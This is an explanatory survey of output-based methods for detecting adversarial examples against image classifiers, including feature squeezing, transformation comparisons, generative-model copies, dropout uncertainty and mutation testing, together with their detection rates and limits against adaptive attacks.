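# Detecting Adversarial Examples by Comparing Model Outputs, and the Limits of the Method

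## What an output-based detector sees and what it must decide

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The change can be too small for a person to notice. For example, a handwritten 1 on a cheque may still look like a 1 to the clerk while the bank's software reads it as a 7. Carlini and Wagner (2017) noted in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that such inputs exist in nearly every domain where people use neural networks. Most early defences tried to make models classify these inputs correctly, and most of those attempts failed. Some researchers then tried to detect adversarial examples and reject them, which looked easier.

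An output-based detector tries to identify adversarial inputs using only the model's predictions. It usually makes an altered copy of each input by blurring it, rounding its pixel values, adding noise or masking part of it. It then runs the model on both versions and flags the input if the two outputs differ too much. The method requires no changes to the model and catches many attacks designed without knowledge of the detector, but attackers who know about it often evade it.

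### From pixels to probabilities

A classifier takes an input, such as an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. To a neural network the image is a list of numbers, one per pixel for greyscale and three per pixel for colour, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The last layer of the network produces a raw score for every class. These scores are the logits. The softmax function converts logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

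pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The softmax outputs lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The class with the largest probability becomes the predicted label, and researchers call that probability the model's confidence. With three classes and logits of 5, 2 and 1, the outputs are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Raising the top logit from 5 to 6 increases the confidence to 0.976.

Softmax discards some information. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) describes another loss, which is that once one logit is far ahead, rounding hides any further growth. For example, top logits of 20 and 40, with other logits at 2 and 1, both give a confidence that rounds to 1.000. A detector that can read logits therefore has slightly more information than one that receives only probabilities.

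### How attackers change an input

An attacker changes an original input x into x′. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives x′ any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives x′ the wrong label t that the attacker chose beforehand. In both cases, the size of the perturbation x′ − x must not exceed a limit ε. This limit is a proxy for human perception, which nobody knows how to put into a formula.

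Size depends on the measure, and three are in common use:

- L0 counts how many pixels changed, however large each change.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add them up, take the root.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single value.

Two changes to an image can be almost the same size by one of the three measures and very different by another. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values. Shifting every value by 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 256-level scale, gives an L∞ size of about 0.03 and an L2 size of 1.74. Turning one black pixel white gives almost the same L2 size, 1.73, but an L∞ size of 1. A person would hardly notice the first change but could easily spot the white pixel. A value of ε can therefore be interpreted only if the measure is known.

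Five attacks, or families of attacks, recur in the literature on detection. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, used all of them except PGD, which they describe as a variant of BIM:

- **FGSM** (fast gradient sign method) works out, for every pixel, which direction increases the model's error, and moves each pixel by ε in that direction, all in one step.
- **BIM** (basic iterative method) repeats FGSM in small steps, trimming the result each time so that it stays within ε. **PGD** (projected gradient descent) is BIM from a random starting point.
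- **DeepFool** approximates the boundaries between classes by flat planes and looks for the smallest L2 change that crosses one.
- **JSMA** (Jacobian saliency map approach) changes as few pixels as it can, choosing at each step those that most favour the target class.
- **Carlini-Wagner** attacks, or CW, search for the smallest change that makes the target class win, working on the logits. There is a version for each of the three measures.

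Attacks differ greatly in strength. In Xu, Evans and Qi's trials on 100 small colour photographs, FGSM took 0.02 seconds per image and succeeded on 85% of them. The L∞ version of CW took 225 seconds per image and succeeded on all of them, with somewhat smaller perturbations.

Nearly all of this work uses the same few image collections. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as trucks and airplanes. ImageNet has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers commonly resize the images to 224 × 224 pixels. MNIST is by far the easiest of the three, and a detector that works on it may not work on other collections.

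### What the attacker knows

A detector's performance depends heavily on what the attacker knows about it. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of this knowledge, adapting a scheme from *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio and colleagues, 2013).

An attacker with no knowledge of the detector attacks only the model. An attacker with partial knowledge knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters or the exact training data. This attacker usually builds a substitute from similar data, attacks the substitute, and relies on the resulting examples also working against the real system, which they often do. An attacker with full knowledge has the parameters of both the model and the detector and can search directly for an input that gets past both. Even this attacker must stay within ε of the original input, and Biggio and colleagues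 likewise set a maximum distance from the original sample in their "perfect knowledge" case.

An unaware attack is designed without regard to the detector, while an adaptive attack is designed both to make the model err and to evade the detector.

Papers use "white-box" both for attackers who know about the detector and for attackers who don't. Xu and colleagues ran white-box attacks in which the attacker had full access to the trained model, but they assumed the attacker did not know about the detector. In *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), a white-box attacker has access to the detector's decision rule. Two papers can therefore both report detecting white-box attacks after testing different things, so readers need to check what the attacker knew and could access in each.

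### Where a detector can look

Some detectors examine only the input and don't use the model. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, decomposed images into principal components, which are patterns ranked by how much of the variation in the data they account for. Adversarial images put unusual weight on the low-ranked components. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner traced this effect to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in natural digits but which attacks change slightly. On CIFAR-10, using their own stronger attack, they found no difference between natural and adversarial images.

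Other detectors use the hidden layers' activations, the intermediate values the network computes between pixels and logits. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), for example, measures inconsistencies between layers of the same model for a single input.

A third approach is to train a separate detector on legitimate and adversarial inputs. Such a detector can also use hidden layers, as when Metzen and colleagues fed a network's intermediate values into a second network. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, that detector caught 99% of examples from simple attacks such as FGSM. Against CW, the best version they could train caught 81% of examples but also flagged 28% of legitimate images. Xu and colleagues had objected that trained detectors need many adversarial examples and tend to fit the attacks that produced those examples.

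Output-based detectors need only to run the model and read its output, so they can work on a model whose internals are inaccessible. They are also easier to transfer to a different model. *GraphRectify* (2026) notes that replacing the underlying network may change both the number and the distribution of the values that a hidden-layer detector uses. A softmax output still has one entry per class. Xu and colleagues classify their output-based method as "prediction inconsistency", while *FeatureLens* (2025) groups output responses with hidden layers as "model-based" detection.

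### Reading a single output

The simplest output-based detector runs the model once, without making an altered copy of the input, and rejects the input if the confidence is low. The idea comes from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which used it to detect ordinary mistakes and inputs unlike anything in the training data, rather than adversarial examples.

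"A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks" evaluates maximum softmax probability by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen bad input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Maximum softmax probability reached 0.93 at separating wrong from right predictions on CIFAR-10. The confidence values themselves were unreliable. Wrong predictions still had an average confidence of 80%, and an MNIST classifier given random noise had an average of 91%. This happens because the exponential in the softmax formula turns modest differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. The ranking was still useful because correct predictions tended to have even higher confidence.

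*Early Methods*, by the same authors, applies the idea to attacks. It uses the maximum probability and the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the softmax output from a uniform distribution, which measures how peaked the output is. Many attacks of the time stopped changing the image once the wrong class reached about 50% probability. Legitimate images usually have a maximum probability well above that, so such examples are easy to detect.

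But nothing obliges an attacker to stop at 50%. The CW attack has a setting for exactly this. The part of its objective that deals with the label is

max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ , −κ )

where t is the target class and κ (kappa) is a number the attacker picks. The attack keeps pushing until the target's logit leads every other logit by κ. With κ = 0 the wrong label barely wins. With κ = 10 and ten classes, the confidence must be above 99.9% whatever the other logits are, because the nine rivals together contribute at most 9 × exp(−10), about 0.0004, for each unit the target contributes.

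Many attacks produce high confidence without trying to evade a detector. The CIFAR-10 model in Xu and colleagues' study had an average confidence of 92% on the test set and 95% on BIM examples. Its average on JSMA examples was only 40% to 43%, so a rule against low confidence would catch many of those but miss most of the BIM examples. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) measured the effect for PGD on 14 CIFAR-10 networks. The AUROC of maximum softmax probability was 0.370 at an L∞ limit of 2/255, 0.105 at 4/255 and 0.023 at 8/255. Values below 0.5 mean that the attacked images usually had higher confidence than the clean ones.

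A detector could instead reject inputs on which the model's confidence is too high. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* proposes a similar rule, using a threshold on logits to identify what it calls over-optimised examples. This should catch attacks that push confidence above the level of legitimate inputs, but an attacker can evade it by setting κ so that the confidence falls within the legitimate range.

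Hendrycks and Gimpel tried that evasion themselves. They forced their attack to keep the peakedness of the output within one standard deviation of the average for clean images. It still succeeded 83% of the time, but the average L2 size of the perturbation rose from 0.43 to 1.38. They conceded that an attacker could already bypass the detector, but argued that evasion at least made the attack cruder. Later results weaken that argument. Their attack was crude even when it ignored the detector, needing an L∞ change of 0.081, more than twice the now-standard limit of 8/255. Vashagh and Razavi-Far stayed within that limit and optimised PGD directly against maximum softmax probability on three image datasets. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean inputs, the detector caught between 0.03% and 2.3% of the successful adversarial examples.

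### Comparing two outputs

Unlike confidence alone, a second output gives the detector evidence of whether the prediction stays the same after a small, harmless change to the input. The literature describes comparing "clean and perturbed inputs", which can mislead because the phrase covers two different pairs of inputs.

In an experiment, researchers have both the original input x and the attacked version x′, and can compare the model's outputs on them. These outputs will differ because the attack is designed to change the output. The rate at which the label changes between x and x′ therefore measures the attack's success and has no bearing on detection. A deployed detector receives a single input that may have been tampered with, and if it has, the detector has no access to the original. It must therefore make an altered copy, T(input), and compare the model's outputs on the input and the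 copy. The detector thus compares outputs on x and T(x) for a legitimate input, and on x′ and T(x′) for an adversarial example.

Suppose an attacker has altered a photograph of a truck so that the model labels it "frog" with 99% confidence. The detector blurs the altered photograph and runs the model again, which now returns "truck" with 70% confidence. The disagreement score, which is the difference between the two outputs, is large here. The model would probably have labeled the original photograph "truck" both before and after blurring.

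Xu and colleagues assume that the alteration should reverse the effect of the attacker's perturbation on adversarial examples and leave predictions on legitimate inputs mostly unchanged. The first requirement can be weaker for detection than for repair. The altered copy of the frog need not be classified as a truck, as long as the output changes enough to notice.

Kalita and Singh put a condition on when this comparison is worth making. Call the lead of the top logit over the runner-up the margin, and let the displacement be the L2 distance by which the alteration moves the whole set of logits. They prove that the label can flip only if

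margin ≤ √2 × displacement

The first output already contains the margin, so the altered copy can add information only if, among inputs with the same logits, the alteration moves the outputs of those the detector should flag differently from the rest. For ordinary mistakes on clean images, the two groups moved almost identically. At a fixed margin, the displacement separated wrong predictions from right ones with an AUROC of 0.515, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

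The result was quite different for adversarial examples. Kalita and Singh made six altered copies of each image, using a 2° rotation, slight changes of brightness and contrast, faint noise, a mild blur and JPEG compression. Their score combined the share of copies that kept the label with the change in confidence. It reached AUROCs of 0.829, 0.800 and 0.726 against the same PGD attacks that had reduced the AUROC of maximum softmax probability to 0.370, 0.105 and 0.023. This is a reasonable case for running the model seven times instead of once, but only where someone may have manipulated the confidence itself. The attacks were also made without knowledge of the detector.

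### Accepting or rejecting

If the disagreement score exceeds a chosen threshold, the system rejects the input, which means that it withholds the model's prediction. Otherwise, it returns the prediction. The main difference from adversarial training is that rejection does not supply the right answer. Adversarial training puts adversarial examples into the training data in the hope that the model will label them correctly. Its success is measured by robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation.

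At a given threshold, a detector's detection rate is the share of successful adversarial examples it rejects, and its false positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs it rejects. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never lowers one. Under these definitions, rejecting an unaltered photograph that the model misclassifies still counts as a false positive, even though the user may be better off without the answer.

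What happens after the detector rejects an input depends on the system around the model. A medical triage tool can pass the case to a person. Xu and colleagues give the example of an autonomous drone that returns to its base. An online service can trace the client who sent the input and block them. Xu and colleagues see a particular benefit for online services, because someone disguising malware may need only one version that gets past the classifier but may try a great many to find it. If the detector flags some of the failed attempts, the operator has a chance to act before one succeeds.

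## Comparing predictions before and after simplifying the input

The standard output-based detector is feature squeezing, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2017. It relies on the fact that images hold more detail than a classifier needs. For example, a greyscale pixel can take 256 values, yet people can read a handwritten digit in pure black and white. The surplus detail mostly helps an attacker, who can hide a perturbation in it. Feature squeezing makes a copy of the image with less detail, so many slightly different images produce the same copy. If an original image and its attacked version produce the same copy, squeezing has removed the perturbation.

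### Three ways to simplify an image

The first way is to reduce the colour depth, which means rounding pixel values to fewer levels. For a pixel value v between 0 and 1 and a depth of i bits, the new value is

v′ = round( v × (2ⁱ − 1) ) / (2ⁱ − 1)

The result is still on a 0-to-1 scale, so the model can process it without any change. At 1 bit, every value below 0.5 becomes 0 and every value above it becomes 1.

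This 1-bit filter works very well on MNIST, where most pixels are close to black or white. Suppose an attacker can shift every pixel by up to 0.30. A background pixel might go from 0.10 to 0.40 and a pixel in a pen stroke from 0.90 to 0.60, but the filter still turns the first into 0 and the second into 1. Only pixels that started between 0.20 and 0.80 can flip. When Xu and colleagues filtered examples from the L∞ version of the CW attack, the model's accuracy on them rose from 0% to 100%, while its accuracy on legitimate digits fell only from 99.43% to 99.33%.

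Rounding can't undo a large change to a few pixels. If an attacker turns a black pixel white, its value goes from 0 to 1, and rounding leaves it at 1. The 1-bit filter didn't restore the right label on any of the examples from the L0 version of CW.

Median smoothing suits attacks that change only a few pixels. It slides a small window over the image and replaces each pixel with the median of the values in the window. In a 3 × 3 window with eight black pixels and one white one, the median is black, so the white pixel disappears. An attacker would have to change five of the nine pixels to move the median. But if the attacker raises all nine values by 0.1, the median also rises by 0.1, so smoothing does little against small changes spread over the whole image. On MNIST, the 3 × 3 filter restored the right label on 59% to 67% of the L0 CW examples, depending on the target class, but raised accuracy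 on BIM examples only from 9% to 14%.

The third method, non-local means, replaces a patch with the average of similar patches from a larger area of the image. Noise that varies from patch to patch tends to cancel out, while an edge that all the patches share remains. This makes the method gentler than median smoothing. Accuracy on legitimate CIFAR-10 images was 94.84% without a filter, 91.18% after non-local means and 89.29% after a 2 × 2 median filter. Non-local means was nearly useless against the L0 CW attack, with 11% accuracy. Xu and colleagues didn't use it on MNIST because similar patches are hard to find in such simple images.

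Rounding removes perturbations less completely from colour photographs, because their pixel values are spread over the whole range and many lie near a cutoff. At 4 bits the levels are 1/15, or about 0.067, apart. The L∞ CW perturbations on CIFAR-10 averaged about 0.012. If pixel values are spread evenly, a shift of that size pushes about 18% of them across a cutoff, and each of those then changes by the full 0.067. Rounding therefore disrupts the attacker's pattern without removing it. Even so, it raised accuracy on these examples from 0% to about 70% and lowered accuracy on legitimate images by less than two percentage points.

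### The L1 score and the joint score

The detector now has two softmax outputs, p for the input and q for the altered copy. Xu and colleagues use the L1 distance between them as the disagreement score:

score = Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The score is 0 when the two outputs are identical and 2 when the model is certain of one class for the input and certain of another for the simplified copy.

For example, a model with three classes might output (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) on one input and (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) on its altered copy. The differences are 0.75, 0.75 and 0, which add up to a score of 1.5. This is above 1.1402, the threshold the paper uses for CIFAR-10, so the detector rejects the input. If the model outputs (0.92, 0.05, 0.03) on a second input and (0.85, 0.10, 0.05) on its copy, the differences are 0.07, 0.05 and 0.02. The score is only 0.14, so the detector accepts the input.

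Half the score is the amount of probability that has moved from some classes to others, so a threshold of 1.1402 allows a shift of up to 57% of the total. The paper's threshold for MNIST is only 0.0029, which allows a shift of about 0.15%, because simplifying a digit hardly changes the model's output.

A single altered copy is rarely enough, since the operator doesn't know which attack to expect. The detector therefore makes several copies and takes the largest of their scores as the joint score. For CIFAR-10, the copies come from 5-bit rounding, a 2 × 2 median filter and non-local means. The detector uses the maximum because different alterations undo different perturbations, and the one that works should give the highest score. But for a legitimate image, the maximum comes from the alteration that does the most damage, which either causes more false positives or forces the operator to raise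 the threshold.

A shared threshold also makes the gentler alterations less effective at detection. Xu and colleagues set each threshold so that no more than 5% of the legitimate images in their training set exceeded it. For 5-bit rounding alone on CIFAR-10, that threshold was 0.3301, but in the joint detector the rounding score must exceed 1.1402 to trigger an alarm. They expected separate thresholds to work better but left this for later work.

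These single-copy thresholds also show how much an alteration changes the model's predictions on legitimate images. On MNIST, the threshold was 0.0005 for the 1-bit filter and 0.0390 for the 3 × 3 median. On CIFAR-10, the threshold for the 1-bit filter was 1.9997, almost the maximum, because the filter leaves only eight colours and often changes the prediction completely. At that threshold, it detected about 1% of the successful adversarial examples. A very low threshold can detect adversarial examples even when the alteration doesn't restore the right label. On MNIST, the 1-bit filter never restored the right label on L0 CW examples, but 56% of them still scored above the threshold.

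Taking the maximum means raising an alarm if any copy exceeds the threshold. A later version of *HAWKEYE*, a detector that compares each image with rounded copies, proposes raising it only if all copies do. Suppose two detectors with independent errors each catch 95% of attacks and wrongly flag 10% of legitimate inputs. Requiring both to flag an input gives a detection rate of about 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Requiring only one gives 99.75% and 19%. In practice the errors overlap. When *HAWKEYE* required agreement between two detectors for FGSM on CIFAR-10, the false positive rate fell only from about 11% to 7%. Requiring agreement also makes evasion easier, because an attacker needs to evade only one detector.

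### Other ways to compare the outputs

The general formula in *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games* (2020) separates the choice of distance between outputs from the choice of how to combine the distances from several copies of the input. Feature squeezing uses the L1 distance and takes the maximum, but other options exist for both.

The simplest comparison checks only whether the label has changed. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017) uses this rule, which needs no threshold. The rule can disagree with the L1 score in both directions. If the output moves from (0.55, 0.40, 0.05) to (0.40, 0.55, 0.05), the label changes but the L1 score is only 0.30, so feature squeezing would accept the input at the CIFAR-10 threshold. If the output moves from (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) to (0.38, 0.32, 0.30), the label stays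 the same but the score is 1.20, so feature squeezing would reject the input.

The changed-label rule has no threshold to adjust, so its results depend heavily on how strong the alteration is. Coarse rounding changes the labels of legitimate images, while fine rounding leaves too much of the attacker's perturbation in place. Liang and colleagues adapted the strength to each image's entropy, which measures how much information its pixel values contain. They rounded simple images such as digits coarsely and did not smooth them, because an attacker has to perturb such images heavily. In one example, fooling a model on a digit took at least 50 times the perturbation needed for a colour photograph. They rounded detailed images more finely, then smoothed those with high enough entropy. The method caught 95% of about 21,700 adversarial examples made without knowledge of it, and 97.8% of its alarms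 were correct.

The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) judged that this approach suits only very small perturbations and needs more testing against iterative attacks. Liang and colleagues did test it against two iterative attacks, DeepFool and CW. But both attacks look for the smallest perturbation that fools the model, so those tests don't show whether the approach works on larger ones.

Another option is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the input's output from the copy's:

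KL = Σᵢ pᵢ log( pᵢ / qᵢ )

With natural logarithms, the KL divergences for the two inputs in the worked example are 1.47 and 0.02. Unlike L1, KL divergence has no upper limit. Suppose a two-class model gives its first class 99% on the original input. If it gives that class 1% on the simplified copy, L1 is 1.96 and the KL divergence is 4.5. If it gives that class 0.01% instead, L1 rises only to 1.98, but the KL divergence rises to 9.1. KL can therefore rank extreme disagreements whose L1 scores are almost equal. It also depends on which output comes first, so a threshold set for one order can't be reused for the other. Xu and colleagues called L1 a natural choice that turned out to work well, and left the comparison with other distances to future work.

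A single number can't show which classes' scores rose or fell. Koo, Roth and Bagchi (2019), in *HAWKEYE*, therefore kept the whole vector of differences between the logits for the input and for a rounded copy, and trained a small neural network to use that vector to classify the input as legitimate or adversarial. They argued that a fixed L1 threshold suits only one size of perturbation. In their tests, a threshold that caught 91% of attacks at an L∞ size of 32/255 caught 58% at 2/255. Lowering the threshold enough to catch 90% of the smaller attacks raised the false positive rate from 3.8% to 17.9%.

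The later version of *HAWKEYE* makes it clearer what the extra information is by including a simpler classifier that models each group's difference vectors by their averages and spread. On MNIST, the two groups' averages did not separate clearly, but the spread was much larger for adversarial examples, by an amount that varied between classes. An L1 score reflects the larger spread but not this variation. Using logits instead of probabilities mattered less. Neither was clearly better, although probabilities tended to produce more false positives.

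Like other trained detectors, *HAWKEYE* must be trained on adversarial examples, but its simpler classifier needed only about 100 of them. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, detectors trained on FGSM attacks mostly detected PGD and CW attacks as well, but in one configuration the detection rate on a new attack fell to nearly zero. Operators should therefore test a trained detector on attacks outside its training data.

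### Rotating, shifting and resizing the image

The comparison can also use a copy that is altered but not simplified, such as one that has been rotated, sheared, scaled or translated. These are affine changes, which keep straight lines straight and preserve the ratios of distances along them. A good classifier should still label a slightly rotated ship as a ship. The rotation leaves the attacker's perturbation in the image but moves it to pixels for which the attacker did not compute it.

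In *Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations*, Mekala, Magnusson and colleagues (2019) tested this comparison on a classifier for 15 kinds of ships, aircraft and similar objects. The name comes from metamorphic testing, which checks how a program's output changes when its input does, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. They measured disagreement as the change in the model's confidence in its original label. Rotating the image by 0.5° changed this confidence by an average of 0.5 percentage points on legitimate images and 33 points on adversarial ones. In one case the confidence in "submarine" fell from about 73% to 13%, and the label changed to "carrier ship".

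A single rotation still missed many attacks, so Mekala and colleagues applied each type of transformation in up to 60 increasing steps. At every step they set a cutoff at the mean change for legitimate images plus 1.5 standard deviations, and they flagged an input if it exceeded the cutoff at any step. Translation caught 93.7% of adversarial examples, shear 90%, scaling 85.3% and rotation 79.3%. They reported no false positives for translation, shear or scaling, and a 3% false positive rate for rotation.

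The zero false-positive rate on new images is surprising given the detection rule. At the first translation step, the cutoff works out to about 11 percentage points, but the model's output changed by 75 points on at least one of the legitimate images used to set it, so the rule would have flagged that image. Checking 59 more steps can only add alarms. The study used only one attack, FGSM, and its model was unusually tolerant of these transformations because its training data included transformed images.

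### Which alterations separate the two kinds of input

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) make the most direct comparison in *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection*. They tested nine kinds of alteration on the same ImageNet classifier, with KL divergence as the score and a separate threshold for each alteration. The table gives the share of adversarial examples caught and the share of legitimate images passed for some of these alterations.

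| Altered copy | CW caught | FGSM caught | BIM caught | Legitimate images passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 4 bits | 100% | 41% | 9% | 67% |
| Median smoothing | 99% | 77% | 53% | 88% |
| Maximum filter | 96% | 71% | 88% | 79% |
| Shift by one pixel each way | 100% | 78% | 32% | 91% |
| Horizontal flip | 99% | 80% | 41% | 88% |
| Vertical flip | 93% | 77% | 65% | 57% |
| Rotation by 30° | 93% | 83% | 79% | 73% |
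| Enlargement by 1.2 | 100% | 75% | 8% | 89% |

Almost any alteration exposes CW examples, even a shift by one pixel. BIM examples are much harder to detect, and the alterations that catch most of them tend to be rough ones that also change the model's predictions for legitimate images. The maximum filter, which replaces each pixel with the brightest value around it, is one of the better compromises. The results also depend heavily on which changes the model has learned to ignore, as the two flips show. A mirrored photograph usually looks natural, but an upside-down one often doesn't, and the vertical flip wrongly flagged 43% of legitimate images.

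The size of the perturbations partly explains this. Liu and colleagues limited FGSM and BIM perturbations to 0.1, which they describe as low. On a scale from 0 to 1, this is about three times the usual 8/255. It is also larger than the 0.067 between neighbouring levels at 4 bits, so rounding to those levels can't be expected to undo a change that large.

But perturbation size can't be the whole explanation. Xu and colleagues found the same weakness on CIFAR-10, where their best single alteration caught 98% or more of the CW examples, 55% of the BIM examples and 19% of the FGSM examples. They suspected that FGSM and BIM make larger perturbations, but they measured smaller average perturbations for BIM than for L∞ CW, in both L∞ and L2. How the attacks search may matter more. CW looks for the smallest change that achieves its goal, so a slight disturbance may be enough to undo the result. BIM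 keeps increasing the model's error for a set number of steps, so its examples may end up further from the boundary with the correct class.

The studies also disagree about smoothing. In tests by Xu and colleagues, a 2 × 2 median filter was the best single alteration for nearly every attack on CIFAR-10, but Koo and colleagues found blurring far worse than rounding and left it out. Koo and colleagues tested only FGSM and its iterated form, neither of which makes the large, isolated changes that median smoothing removes best. They also used a trained classifier instead of an L1 threshold. In *Detecting and Correcting Adversarial Images Using Image Processing Operations*, Nguyen, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2019) observed more generally that such operations reduce the attacker's perturbation and barely affect normal images. The table shows that this depends on both the operation and the attack.

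Liu and colleagues responded by combining all nine alterations in a detector called AdvJudge. It feeds the nine KL scores into a small neural network, which can learn to give some scores more weight than others. AdvJudge reached an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.90 for the best single alteration. They traced its decisions back to the scores and found that the flip contributed most to recognising adversarial images and rounding the least. They trained and tested AdvJudge on the same three attacks, so the improvement may not carry over to others.

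### Copies from a generative model

The most elaborate altered copies come from a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images. *Adversarial Detection by Latent Style Transformations* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2020) uses one to edit a feature that should not affect the label. In face recognition, for example, adding a smile should not change whom the system identifies.

VASA uses StyleGAN2, a network that generates an image from a list of numbers called a latent code. An encoder first finds a code that reproduces the input as closely as possible. The system then moves this code in many small steps along a direction that corresponds to smiling, which the researchers found from labelled examples, and generates a new image at each step. The consistency score is the share of these images that keep the input's label, so here a low score signals an attack. Legitimate images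 scored close to 100% on average and adversarial ones below 20%. With a threshold set from legitimate images alone, the detector caught 99.6% of CW examples on MNIST while passing 99.9% of legitimate digits. On face photographs of 1024 × 1024 pixels, it caught 92% and passed 99.3%.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the attacker tuning the perturbation to a single image, which makes its effect on edited versions unpredictable. But much of the detector's success may come from regenerating the image, because the generator has learned to produce natural faces and may fail to reproduce the attacker's perturbation. Some regenerated copies of adversarial examples were labeled correctly again. The detector still caught more than 85% of attacks with edits much smaller than the default. Larger edits made the labels of legitimate images less stable too.

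The method detected more than 90% of the adversarial examples from every attack tested on faces, including the iterative attacks that most simple alterations fail to expose. Those attacks had an L∞ limit of 0.01, a tenth of the limit that Liu and colleagues used, so the results are not directly comparable. The method needs far more computation than a median filter. Training at the highest resolution took about six days on eight GPUs, and each input needs hundreds of optimisation steps to refine its latent code before the system generates 1,000 copies. Each generator covers only one kind of subject, such as faces, cats or cars, so the method is unsuitable for a general classifier with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

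## Measuring how predictions vary under noise, dropout and masking

A detector that alters an input in a few fixed ways can miss an attack whose perturbation survives all of them. Other detectors run the model dozens or hundreds of times, making a slightly different change to the input or the network each time, and measure how much the outputs vary. A legitimate input should get roughly the same answer each time. An adversarial example depends on a perturbation fitted to one image and one network, so small changes to either may undo its effect.

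### Switching off random units

Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a network at each training step, so that the network doesn't come to rely on any one of them. Normally all the units are on when the network is in use. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, left dropout on and ran each input through the network 50 times. Every run uses a different random part of the network. They measured the variation between the outputs ŷ₁, …, ŷ_T of the T runs as

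U(x) = (1/T) Σᵢ ‖ŷᵢ‖² − ‖(1/T) Σᵢ ŷᵢ‖²

where ‖ŷ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of ŷ. The formula takes the mean squared norm of the outputs and subtracts the squared norm of their mean. This equals the sum of the variances of the class probabilities.

Suppose a two-class model gives (1, 0) on one run and (0, 1) on the next. Both outputs have a squared norm of 1, so the first term of U is 1. Their mean, (0.5, 0.5), has a squared norm of 0.5, so U = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If both runs give (1, 0), U is 0. It is also 0 if both give (0.5, 0.5), because U measures variation between runs and ignores low confidence. Outputs of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4) give U = 0.02, even though both runs predict the same label. Carlini and Wagner used 0.02 as their threshold for MNIST.

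The method works only on networks trained with dropout, and the operator must be able to switch units off. It therefore can't protect a model that the operator can only query, even though the score is computed from outputs alone.

Feinman and colleagues compared the dropout uncertainty, U, of each adversarial example with that of the original image. On CIFAR-10, U was higher for about 93% of JSMA and CW examples. It was higher for 83% of BIM examples when the attack stopped as soon as the label changed, but for only 4% when the attack ran for a fixed number of steps well beyond that point. An example deep inside the wrong class gets the same wrong answer from nearly every random part of the network, so its U is low.

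Feinman and colleagues added a second measurement to catch the adversarial examples that dropout missed. It estimates how close an input's last-hidden-layer values are to those of training images with the same label. This closeness fell for 99% of the BIM examples that dropout missed. A classifier trained on both measurements reached an AUROC of 0.926 on MNIST and 0.855 on CIFAR-10, but it is hard to judge dropout alone from those figures.

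Carlini and Wagner tested dropout alone. They used 30 runs, having found that the exact number hardly mattered above 20. On MNIST, the detector caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA examples with a false positive rate below 1%. Against CW attacks that did not account for the detector, it caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, although most detectors do worse on CIFAR-10.

### Counting label changes

A detector can also leave the network unchanged and randomly alter the input. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing*, measured the share of randomly altered copies that the network labelled differently from the original input. With the smallest changes on MNIST, the label changed for 0.13% of the copies of correctly classified digits, compared with 4.9% for FGSM examples and 10.4% for CW examples.

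The relative difference is large, but all three rates are low, so the operator can learn little from a few runs. At a rate of 5%, there is a 36% chance that all 20 copies keep the label. Larger changes make label flips more common but shrink the relative difference. At ten times the step size, the rates were 6.3% for normal digits, 19.3% for FGSM and 27.1% for CW.

Their answer is to let the number of runs vary, using the sequential probability ratio test. The operator picks a low flip rate p₀ and a higher one p₁. After n copies with c label changes, the test computes how much better p₁ explains the results than p₀ does:

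ratio = p₁ᶜ (1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻ᶜ / ( p₀ᶜ (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ᶜ )

The detector rejects the input once the ratio is high enough, accepts it once the ratio is low enough, and otherwise makes another copy. With p₀ = 5%, p₁ = 15% and an allowed error of 5% in each direction, the limits are 19 and about 0.053. Every label change triples the ratio, so three in a row are enough to reject. Every unchanged label multiplies it by about 0.89, so acceptance takes at least 27 runs. The 5% allowed error applies only to the judgement about the flip rate, not to the chance that the detector mistakes a legitimate image for an attack, because some legitimate images also have high flip rates.

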